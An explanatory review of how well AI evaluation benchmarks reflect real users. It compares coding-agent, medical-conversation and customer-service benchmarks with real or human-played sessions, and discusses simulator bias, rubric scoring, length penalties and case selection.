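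A third of the JetBrains sessions had at least three messages from the user. In these longer sessions, bug fixes and new features accounted for 45% of messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The engineers also asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, and they often switched between kinds of request within a session. A language model labeled the messages by kind of request. Three models given the same sessions agreed on 76% of the labels on average, so small differences between the shares mean little. The longer sessions in SWE-chat had a different mix, with more planning and more requests to run commands, so one group of developers' requests may not reliably predict what another group will ask.

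Slinko and colleagues then tested the effect of giving information in pieces. They had a model split 700 SWE-Bench Pro descriptions into three messages each, keeping every requirement, and sent the messages one after another. Four models attempted the tasks in both forms. The stepwise version roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, by amounts similar to the differences between repeated runs.

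Slinko and colleagues found no stable loss when they delayed information, while Kim and colleagues found a clear loss when they deleted it. The comparison is loose because the models differ. Slinko and colleagues also ran each condition only three times and did no significance tests, so they could have missed a loss of a few points. Their messages were tidier than those in a real conversation. Each one made sense by itself, and none withdrew an earlier request or responded to a mistake by the agent. Slinko and colleagues note that an earlier study of programming exercises found consistent effects from splitting the prompt.

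They also propose a measure of how closely a benchmark resembles a set of real sessions. It compares the lengths of the sessions ($L$), the types of request ($T$) and the transitions from one type to the next ($R$). For each of these, $D$ is a standard distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The score is

$$100 \times \sqrt[3]{(1-D_L)(1-D_T)(1-D_R)} .$$

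The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score 0 against the longer JetBrains sessions because each task has only one message, while those sessions have three or more. Splitting the task descriptions into several messages raises the score to 59.6, and adding questions about how the code works raises it to 77.8. Raising it further is difficult because engineers often request plans and code reviews, and nobody has a reliable way to check either automatically.

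### Cursor's closed benchmark

Cursor tests models on CursorBench, which it builds from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. The benchmark is closed, which protects private code and keeps the tasks out of other companies' training data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median task description length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and its multilingual version.

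In one example from the report, an engineer complains that a job is reported as failed even though its second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer points to about 35 lines of code and some logs and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the real cause is a fault in a tool that converts the code before it runs. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, describes a task consisting of a pasted error trace and the word "fix". Another task tests whether the model will object when the user blames the wrong part of the program.

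Requests like these have many acceptable solutions, so fixed tests would be a poor fit. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that an AI agent grades the work and can accept several answers. It also reports that Cursor cleans the data and deliberately keeps the descriptions short and vague, so requests in CursorBench may be vaguer on average than those Cursor's engineers write. These engineers build coding agents, and other professional developers may write to an agent differently.

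Some models rank differently on CursorBench than on the public multilingual SWE-bench. When Cursor ran both benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 73.8% of the multilingual SWE-bench tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 68.3%, but on CursorBench GPT-5.2 scored 56.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.4%. Seven of the 45 pairs among the ten models compared changed order, which gives a $\tau$ of 0.69. Three of the ten models are Cursor's own. One of these, Composer 2, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on the multilingual SWE-bench but higher on CursorBench, perhaps because Cursor trained it with tools like those in its own editor.

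Cursor changes the tasks in CursorBench as its engineers' work changes, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Anthropic's story gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 72.9%, evidently on an earlier version, since the highest score on Cursor's leaderboard for version 4.1 is 65.4%. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on version 4.1. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. The research group Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench results, but it takes them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they don't independently confirm Cursor's scores.

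CursorBench differs from the public benchmarks in its requests, the size of its tasks, its repositories and its grading, and any of these could have changed the models' ranking. Cursor could isolate the effect of the requests by asking its engineers to write a full description of each task and running the same models with each version of the request.

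## Medical models tested on clinicians' and patients' conversations

OpenAI has published two benchmarks of medical conversations. HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI produced through synthetic generation and adversarial testing by people. HealthBench Professional (April 2026) has 525 cases chosen from 15,079 conversations that physicians wrote. In both, the model receives a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes the next response. The difference between a model's two scores doesn't isolate how much harder clinicians' requests are than invented ones, because the benchmarks also differ in several other ways, as CursorBench does from the public coding benchmarks.

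### Where the conversations came from

The users in HealthBench are either members of the public or health professionals, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compares a Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench and reports finding no published figure for each group's share. The overall HealthBench score therefore mixes lay and expert users in unknown proportions.

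HealthBench Professional covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested their company's medical system on this benchmark. They describe its source material as real clinician chats that include both good-faith requests and red-teaming, in which the physician tries to make the model fail.

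A "physician-written" message can come from a doctor who needs help with today's discharge letter, one who brought a typical task because OpenAI asked for it, or one who is trying to provoke a dangerous answer. Only the first doctor's message is user-typed in the full sense. The other two are closer to annotator-written inputs, even though experts wrote them. The headline score averages over all three kinds, so a hospital that wants to know how a model will handle ordinary work needs a separate score for good-faith messages.

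### Rubric scores and response length

Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation. The HealthBench rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. They cover matters such as facts to include and jargon to avoid, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains. Each criterion $j$ carries $p_j$ points, which are negative if it describes a fault. A language model decides whether the response meets it ($m_j = 1$) or not ($m_j = 0$), and the score is

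$$s = \frac{\sum_j p_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,p_j>0} p_j} .$$

Suppose a parent asks about a feverish baby. The rubric gives 8 points for advising urgent care, 4 for asking the baby's age and 3 for plain language, and deducts 6 for recommending aspirin. A plainly worded response that advises urgent care and recommends aspirin, but doesn't ask the baby's age, gets $8+3-6=5$ points out of 15, or 33%.

A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. With HealthBench Professional, OpenAI introduced an adjustment for this, which the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) also applies to HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations from the first benchmark. The report's figures fit the formula

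$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000),$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length in characters. The constant $c$ is $2.94\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Professional and $7.84\times10^{-5}$ for HealthBench Hard, so another 1,000 characters cost 2.9 points on one and 7.8 on the other.

| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
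| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| KMed-31B | about 42 | 25.3 | about 50 | 43.1 |

(KMed-31B's unadjusted scores follow from its adjusted scores and average response lengths.)

KMed-31B, a medical model, scores about 3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Hard before the adjustment and 16 points lower after it. KMed-31B's responses averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment also increases the difference between KMed-31B's own scores on the two sets from about 8 points to 18, although the requests and responses are the same.

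The rubrics reward thoroughness whether a clinician or a patient wrote the request. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.6 failed mostly by omitting required points rather than by committing faults. It scored 50.3% on HealthBench Professional and 22.2% on HealthBench Hard. The paper's own model, built on Kimi K2.6 and trained partly on examples of omitted points, scored 66.2% and 36.8%. Physicians' responses scored 43.7% on HealthBench Professional. A doctor who writes three correct sentences to a colleague may lose points for what they leave out, so their lower score is weak evidence that the models are better doctors.

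The testing procedure also affects scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that common test software sends the system only the user's last message, which may be "give me a table" with no mention of the subject. Sending the whole conversation raised their system's score from 61.0% to 66.0% with one grading model, and from 52.2% to 58.5% with another. Only 115 of the 525 cases contain an earlier user message, so the first gain is an average of about 23 points across those cases. Changing the grading model moved the total score by 7 to 9 points, more than the gap between many leading models.

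### Selection for difficulty

Test builders often discard cases that models already handle well, because those cases no longer distinguish good models from better ones. Comparing a model's scores on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard shows the effect of this selection cleanly, because both sets come from the same source. OpenAI published its models' scores on both sets in 2025.

| Model | Full HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
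|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 |

Scores fell by 21 to 33 points, but the models stayed in the same order. GPT-4o scored zero, but it may still have gotten some things right, because negative points can cancel positive ones and OpenAI raises any average below zero to zero. The choice of criteria has an even larger effect. On a version whose criteria at least two physicians had validated, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5 (thinking) scored 95.7%.

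Selection can also favour one model over another that does equally well on the original cases. Suppose two models each handle 70% of cases, and the builder keeps only the cases that the first model failed. If the second model fails 60% of those, it scores 40% on the new test. The first model scores zero if it fails them all again.

Test cases drawn from real use can still be unrepresentative. OpenAI built the safety tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) from production conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. HealthBench Professional keeps 3.5% of the 15,079 conversations its builders started with, through what Becker calls targeted filtering. OpenAI would need to score a random sample of the 15,079 as well to show how much harder the chosen cases are than the rest.

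### The same models on both sets

GPT-5 (thinking) scored 67.2% on HealthBench, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 48.1% on HealthBench Professional. The 19-point drop may not be due to the realism of clinicians' requests, because selection of the conversations alone could produce a drop of that size. GPT-5 (thinking) scored 21 points lower on a selected subset of HealthBench, whose conversations came from the same sources as the rest.

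More recent results show no drop. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark scores, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5% on HealthBench Professional and 33.1% on HealthBench Hard. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists 57.0% as the highest score on the full set, from OpenAI's preview of the GPT-5.6 models. All three scores are adjusted for length. The HealthBench Professional score is from July and the others are from June. The website records a rise of 3.8 points for one model on HealthBench Professional between June and July, so the same version might have scored almost equally on HealthBench Professional and the full set.

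Equal scores on clinicians' requests and invented ones would not show that the two are equally easy, either. Selecting harder cases might hide an advantage on clinicians' requests, and an easier mix of topics might hide a disadvantage. The *InclusionMed* (2026) project scored models on HealthBench Professional by type of task. Among ten leading models, the median was 69.1% for patient communication, 55.5% for clinical decisions and 47.0% for medical calculation. Some of these categories contain few cases, but the differences are large enough that changing the mix of tasks could move the total by several points.

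InclusionMed also ran eight models on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional. It dropped HealthBench because the scores were too close together, with a standard deviation of at most 4 points, and kept HealthBench Professional, where they were further apart. That makes the professional set more useful for choosing between current models. The wider spread may come from the clinicians' requests, but it may also come from the selection of cases or the penalty for long responses.

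OpenAI could isolate the effect of the source by drawing random samples from both collections, having the same physicians write all the rubrics, and comparing scores within each topic. Until it does, HealthBench Professional is best used to rank models on its own cases.

### Members of the public with a model's help

A test of the model's next response doesn't measure what the user does with it. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised study at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their decision.

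Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

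When given the doctors' text directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The table shows how often a relevant condition was named as the conversation progressed.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model, given the doctors' text | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 68.6% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% |

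The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and participants using them did so in under 44.2%. The control group did about as well as those participants on this measure and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Part of the first loss comes from what participants typed. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and participants later added more symptoms in only 7 of those. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which invited a narrow answer. Small differences in wording also mattered. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

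More than half of the total loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants chose among them barely better than chance, and 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct. Testing on a held-out split of real patients' messages could detect the loss from models failing to mention a relevant condition, but it would miss the later loss unless people also read the responses and acted on them.

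The study used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but the weakness remains. On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on gathering and clarifying information, one of InclusionMed's eight kinds of criterion. The study's participants were also paid £2.25 to act out an assigned illness with the full scenario in front of them, and in this way their messages resemble annotator-written inputs. Someone who is really ill knows more about the pain than a scenario can describe, but may be too frightened to explain it well.

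### Simulated patients in the same scenarios

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. It received the scenario, an instruction to use lay language, and the same two questions. It held ten conversations with each model per scenario, 300 in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, so the simulation overstated people's success on both measures.

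Inflated scores would matter less if the simulation showed which scenarios give people trouble. To test this, the researchers fitted a line that predicts people's success in each scenario from the simulated patients' success. If simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, a slope of 1 would predict the same difference for people. The slopes for the three models were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the course of action, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for conditions.

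The low slopes for the course of action are weaker evidence against the simulation than they seem. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were right either every time or never, whereas people's success varied. If people succeeded 30% of the time in scenarios where simulated patients always failed, and 60% of the time where simulated patients always succeeded, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had sorted the scenarios perfectly. A rank correlation would test that ability more fairly. This explanation doesn't apply to conditions, where the slopes are about zero. With ten scenarios the estimates are imprecise, but they rule out slopes close to 1.

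Exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical exam benchmark. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help.

### Whether clinicians' messages can stand in for the public's

The first two rows of the Oxford table come close to a direct comparison of expert and lay inputs. Both rows use the same cases and models, but doctors wrote the inputs for one and members of the public typed them for the other. The models' success rates differ by 26 points. A developer who tested a symptom checker only on doctors' descriptions would greatly overestimate how well it works for the public.

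The comparison is imperfect because the doctors wrote complete case descriptions that ended with an explicit question. A doctor typing to a chatbot between appointments might leave out as much as a patient does, but probably different things. The doctor is likely to omit what a colleague would assume and keep the symptom that points to the diagnosis, while a patient may not know which symptom that is. Having doctors consult the same models about the same ten scenarios would show how much of the 26 points comes from professional knowledge and how much from the complete description.

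Experts don't necessarily use the responses well, either. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model's help did only slightly better at diagnosis than those without it, and worse than the model alone. Testing on clinicians' messages therefore doesn't establish how well clinicians will perform with the model. Many current tests don't even include messages from the public. InclusionMed selected four benchmarks from 388 candidates and added one of its own, and none of the five is mainly about helping patients.

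### Synthetic patients in high-risk conversations

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. The configurations scored between 22.1 and 93.1 on a 0–100 scale for how well they explored a risk once it appeared. Testing such conversations on the people who would have them is too dangerous, because it could mean assigning suicidal people to the lowest-scoring configuration.

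GPT-4o plays every patient, as it did in the Oxford simulation. The 200 patient descriptions build on accounts from people who had lived through such crises. The researchers expanded these accounts by systematically varying 122 features, including the combination of risks, their severity, and how openly the patient speaks. A conversation lasts up to 20 turns, and fixed rules determine what the patient reveals and when.

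These rules make the comparison between models fairer. In real use, one chatbot may attract people in worse distress than another, so a difference in outcomes might reflect the people rather than the chatbots. K-Bench tests every configuration on the same 200 patients, so the researchers could also change one setting at a time. Instructions to act as a warm source of emotional support improved the score on risk in 24 of 61 matched pairs and lowered it in 37, with an average change of just 0.11 points.

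Applying the same disclosure rules to every model has a drawback, because a real person may tell a good listener things they would never tell a poor one. The rules include lists of trigger words, so some disclosures presumably depend on what the model asks, but the researchers still decided in advance what would make a patient open up.

A GPT-4o grader scores the conversations. It matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the grader applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did, but the two figures measure different things. If every item were a yes-or-no question and each clinician independently gave the right answer with probability $p$, two clinicians would agree with probability

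$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

Setting this to 0.894 gives $p \approx 0.944$, so a typical clinician would be right as often as the grader matched the consensus. The grader still looks good enough for the purpose, though its agreement was lower (77.5%) on the severity of suicide risk, where clinicians also disagreed most.

The realism of the synthetic patients is harder to establish. The researchers compared the patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a mental health chatbot called Amanda. They cut both into chunks of about 20 words, turned the chunks into embeddings and found that the two sets overlapped substantially. But the people talking to Amanda were speaking, not typing. The original studies also excluded anyone who presented with risk, out of the same ethical concern that justifies using synthetic patients, so the comparison included no real conversations involving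 risk. Comparing 20-word chunks can show that the wording is plausible, but not whether a person would hint at abuse in the third turn, deny it in the fifth and return to it in the twelfth.

A dataset can also be realistic in some respects but not others. Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints*, revised a set of synthetic patient records to make them fuller and more varied. The records became more realistic by the paper's measures of internal structure, but moved further from a set of operational records on the aggregate measures it compared. The synthetic records were much cleaner than the real ones, in which race was unknown for 65% of patients.

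K-Bench is well suited to finding models that miss an obvious danger, since a model that fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about safety is unlikely to do better with a guarded person. A score above 95 is much weaker evidence that a model would be safe for real people in crisis. Researchers could strengthen that evidence by having volunteers and simulated patients discuss the same low-risk problems with the same models, then checking whether the models that fail with one group also fail with the other, as Bean and colleagues did for physical symptoms. This comparison is easier to make in customer service, where a mistaken refund does less harm.

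## Customer-service agents tested with simulated users and with people

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 to test whether an agent can handle a customer's request from beginning to end. The benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following a brief that describes the customer and a goal. The agent can't see the brief, but it has written policy rules, such as one against changing basic-economy tickets, and tools for looking up and changing database records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. The agent passes only if the two match exactly and its messages contain any facts that the task requires.

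### The customer's part in the score

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a shop task in which the customer's card has $1,131 left and the order costs more than $1,160. The brief tells the customer to ask about splitting the payment, then about cancelling only the most expensive item, then about switching every item to its cheapest version, and to cancel the order if none of this works. A customer who explains the whole plan at once lets the agent look for the first option that the policy allows, while one who asks a question at a time makes the agent work without knowing what comes next. If the customer forgets about the cheaper versions and cancels, the agent may fail the task even though it did what the customer asked.

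The score therefore belongs to a pair, an agent $a$ and the users it talks to. A company wants to know the agent's success rate with customers, but the benchmark measures its success rate with a simulator:

$$S(a, \text{simulator}) = S(a, \text{customers}) + b + e_a .$$

Here $b$ is the simulator's average error across the agents being compared, and $e_a$ is the additional error for agent $a$. As with generated search queries, an error shared by every agent does not change their ranking, but a simulator that suits one agent better than another can rank them incorrectly.

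*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's support desk, where the customer also has to operate a simulated phone. Agents' success fell by about 20 points when they had to guide a customer through the steps instead of taking every step themselves, so much of the difficulty comes from dealing with the user. Barres and colleagues also found that the simulated users made errors in 40% of the shop conversations, including critical errors in 12%. The rates were 16% and 6% in the telephone tasks, where the phone's software limits what a customer can do.

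Changing the model that plays the customer changes the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% with GPT-5.4 mini, a weak simulator, to 79.6%. With the other six simulators, it ranged from 72.0% to 79.6%, which is still wide enough to affect comparisons between good agents tested with different simulators.

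### People in the simulator's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines which simulators come closest to people. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States, through a website for paid online studies, to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Participants read the brief, typed their own messages to the agent and filled in a survey afterwards. Three people attempted each task, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

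The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, up to 77.8% of the time. The typical gap is smaller, because 77.8% is the highest of many results, but a 14-point difference is too large to be due to chance in samples of this size.

The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators.

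| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

When the agent asked for a name and postcode in a task about returning an air purifier, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote two full sentences. It finished the task in three messages, whereas the participant took eight. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, but GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Simulators tended to give more details up front and complain less than participants did.

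Some of these differences depend on the set-up. When Seshadri and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a simulator, its messages were about as long as people's but still about twice as likely to contain polite words (39.2% to 19.9%). *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated users with 146 people who were planning trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a skill. The simulated users' messages were nearly five times as long, and they gave the assistant only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people.

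### Why the agent did better with simulators

Zhou and colleagues call simulated customers an "easy mode" and attribute the agent's higher success with them to the fact that they cooperate and give details early. The study shows that simulators behave differently from people and that the agent succeeds more often with most simulators, but it does not measure the effect of each habit separately.

Jain and Sandhu's results are evidence against early disclosure as the main cause. Their simulators' most common fault was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. When a simulator did this, the agent's success rate was 4.3 points lower on average, though the direction of the effect varied between simulators and types of task. In successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call if the simulator had volunteered information, so early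 disclosure saved the agent work without clearly raising its success rate. Simulators departed from their goals much less often, but when they did, the agent's success rate was 52 points lower.

People may depart from the goal more often than simulated users do. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched by difficulty. In the conversations with people, they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of failures and the agent alone for 24.5%. In the simulated conversations, the shares were 40.0% and 48.9%. Participants in the United States failed 54.8% of their tasks. If the same shares applied to all failures, the agent alone would have caused a failure in about 13% of these participants' conversations, compared with about 24% of the simulated ones. The samples are small and assigning blame takes judgement, but the results suggest that the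 agent did worse with people partly because people strayed from the goal.

The people in both studies were paid to act as customers, so they could make mistakes that real customers can't. A participant could misread a brief about four ways to deal with an overcharged card, or fail the task if they changed their mind and cancelled the order, which a real customer is free to do. Real customers, however, may be angrier, less patient or unsure of what they want. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out conversations in which the participant played the role carelessly, which removes some acting errors but may also remove people who behaved like difficult customers. The 63.6% could therefore be too high or too low for a real airline's customers.

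### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare habits in conversation: style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each habit, the score depends on the simulator's average $M$ and people's average $H$:

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} .$$

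GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages, and people used them in 15.3% of theirs. Its politeness score is therefore $100 \times (2 \times 15.3)/(49.0 + 15.3)$, or about 48, where 100 means the two averages are identical.

The fifth part compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap between the two rates at each level, and average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. This average is the calibration error. The last part compares the simulator's survey answers with people's. The index is the mean of the six parts, with the calibration error reversed so that a smaller error scores higher.

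People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another. The closest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

| Who played the customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 0.081 |
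| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 0.081 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.192 |

A high index does not guarantee a good estimate of the agent's success, because the index averages calibration error with measures of conversation. Of the three general-purpose models in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the least like people, but the agent's success rates with it were the closest to those with people. Developers who want to know how often an agent will succeed should look at the calibration error, while those who want realistic messages for training should look at the conversation measures.

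In one experiment, telling a simulator to act more like a person lowered its score. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors on 50 of the tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer despite the instruction to show frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work, but the results show that correcting one habit can make others worse.

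One reason may be that language models give a narrow range of replies. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua asked a model to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media. A better prompt made it take a side instead of hedging, but it kept giving similar reasons, while real commenters also mocked the poster or analysed how Reddit works. Wu and Khatua eventually trained their own simulator, HumanLM, on real people's replies, but a version of it scored lowest of the 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study. Replies to online posts are probably poor training for simulating a customer who is returning an air purifier, so real data may help only if they come from a similar setting.

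Simulated conversations can still look convincing one at a time. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in service industries rated the realism of 200 simulated complaints at an average of 4.12 out of 5. A polite, complete complaint is realistic because some customers write that way, but raters who judge each conversation separately can't detect when nearly every simulated customer does.

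### A comparison in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested a different agent, GPT-4o, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran all 115 shop tasks with four models playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

For the comparison with people, the researchers ran each task five times with GPT-4o simulating the user, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of passes from zero to five. The agent's average success rate with simulated users on these tasks was therefore 50%. Each participant attempted four of them. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table gives results for participants aged 18 to 34, with about 40 in each group, and shows calibration error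 in percentage points.

| Group | Agent's success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |

For the first group, the simulator's average was almost exactly right, but only because its errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. The agent never passed the hardest tasks with simulated users but passed them with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks that it passed 60% of the time with simulated users, it passed with only 39.0% of US participants. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones.

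Part of the underestimation comes from the choice of tasks. A task that an agent passes 20% of the time has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row. Some of the "0%" tasks were probably of this kind, and the agent would have passed them occasionally in new runs with the same simulator. Because the simulated pass rate for these tasks is recorded as zero, any success with people counts as underestimation. This is unlikely to explain all 30.8 points, but a fairer test would use one batch of simulated runs to set the difficulty levels and a separate batch to compare with people. Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by basing difficulty on the average of all their simulators.

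The difference between the two US groups is clearer. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap persisted after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company relying on the simulator would have estimated the agent's average success fairly well for the first group but overestimated it by more than 10 points for the second. The groups differ in both race and dialect, so the study can't show that wording alone caused the gap.

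The smaller differences between countries need more caution because each group of 40 had only about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty. With so few, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of four or five points by chance. The differences in the agent's success between countries were not statistically significant.

Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues instructed it to use fewer polite words, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the same kind of instruction for Kenya increased the error by 8.6.

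### The direction of the error

The simulated patients in the Oxford study overstated people's success, as most general-purpose simulators did in Zhou and colleagues' study. But in the latter study, the agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with the participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism. One of the models sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A simulator can therefore make an agent look better by cooperating too readily, or worse by failing to play its role.

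The right correction to a simulated score depends on the simulator, the tasks and the customers, so a developer can't correct every score by subtracting 14 points. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, with the same simulator and tasks, the correction would have been close to zero on average for one group of Americans and more than 10 points for another.

Neither study shows whether simulators rank agents incorrectly, because each tested only one agent with people. In the formula above, they estimate $b + e_a$ for that agent but can't separate the two terms. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the simulators' index scores stayed in much the same order, but they did not test that agent with people. Testing several agents with the same participants and simulators would show whether simulator results identify the best agent.

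### What counts as success

All the success rates so far come from the database check, but participants in Zhou and colleagues' survey disagreed with it in nearly half of all conversations. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the agent had passed or failed.

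The check and the participants' survey answers measured different things. A participant who wanted a new bottle may be satisfied when the agent confirms the exchange, without knowing that the agent recorded the wrong model. That conversation correctly fails the check. The check is too strict when it accepts only one final state and the agent has found another good solution. If the policy forbids a refund and the agent correctly refuses, the agent passes, but the customer leaves without the money. The survey had a separate answer for clearly explained refusals, and 81% of the conversations that received it passed the check.

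Faults in the tasks may also have caused some of the failures. Sierra's later release, τ³-bench, corrects existing tasks, so the disagreement might be smaller on the current version. Because people and simulators attempted the same tasks, the faults are unlikely to have caused the gap between them, but could have changed its size.

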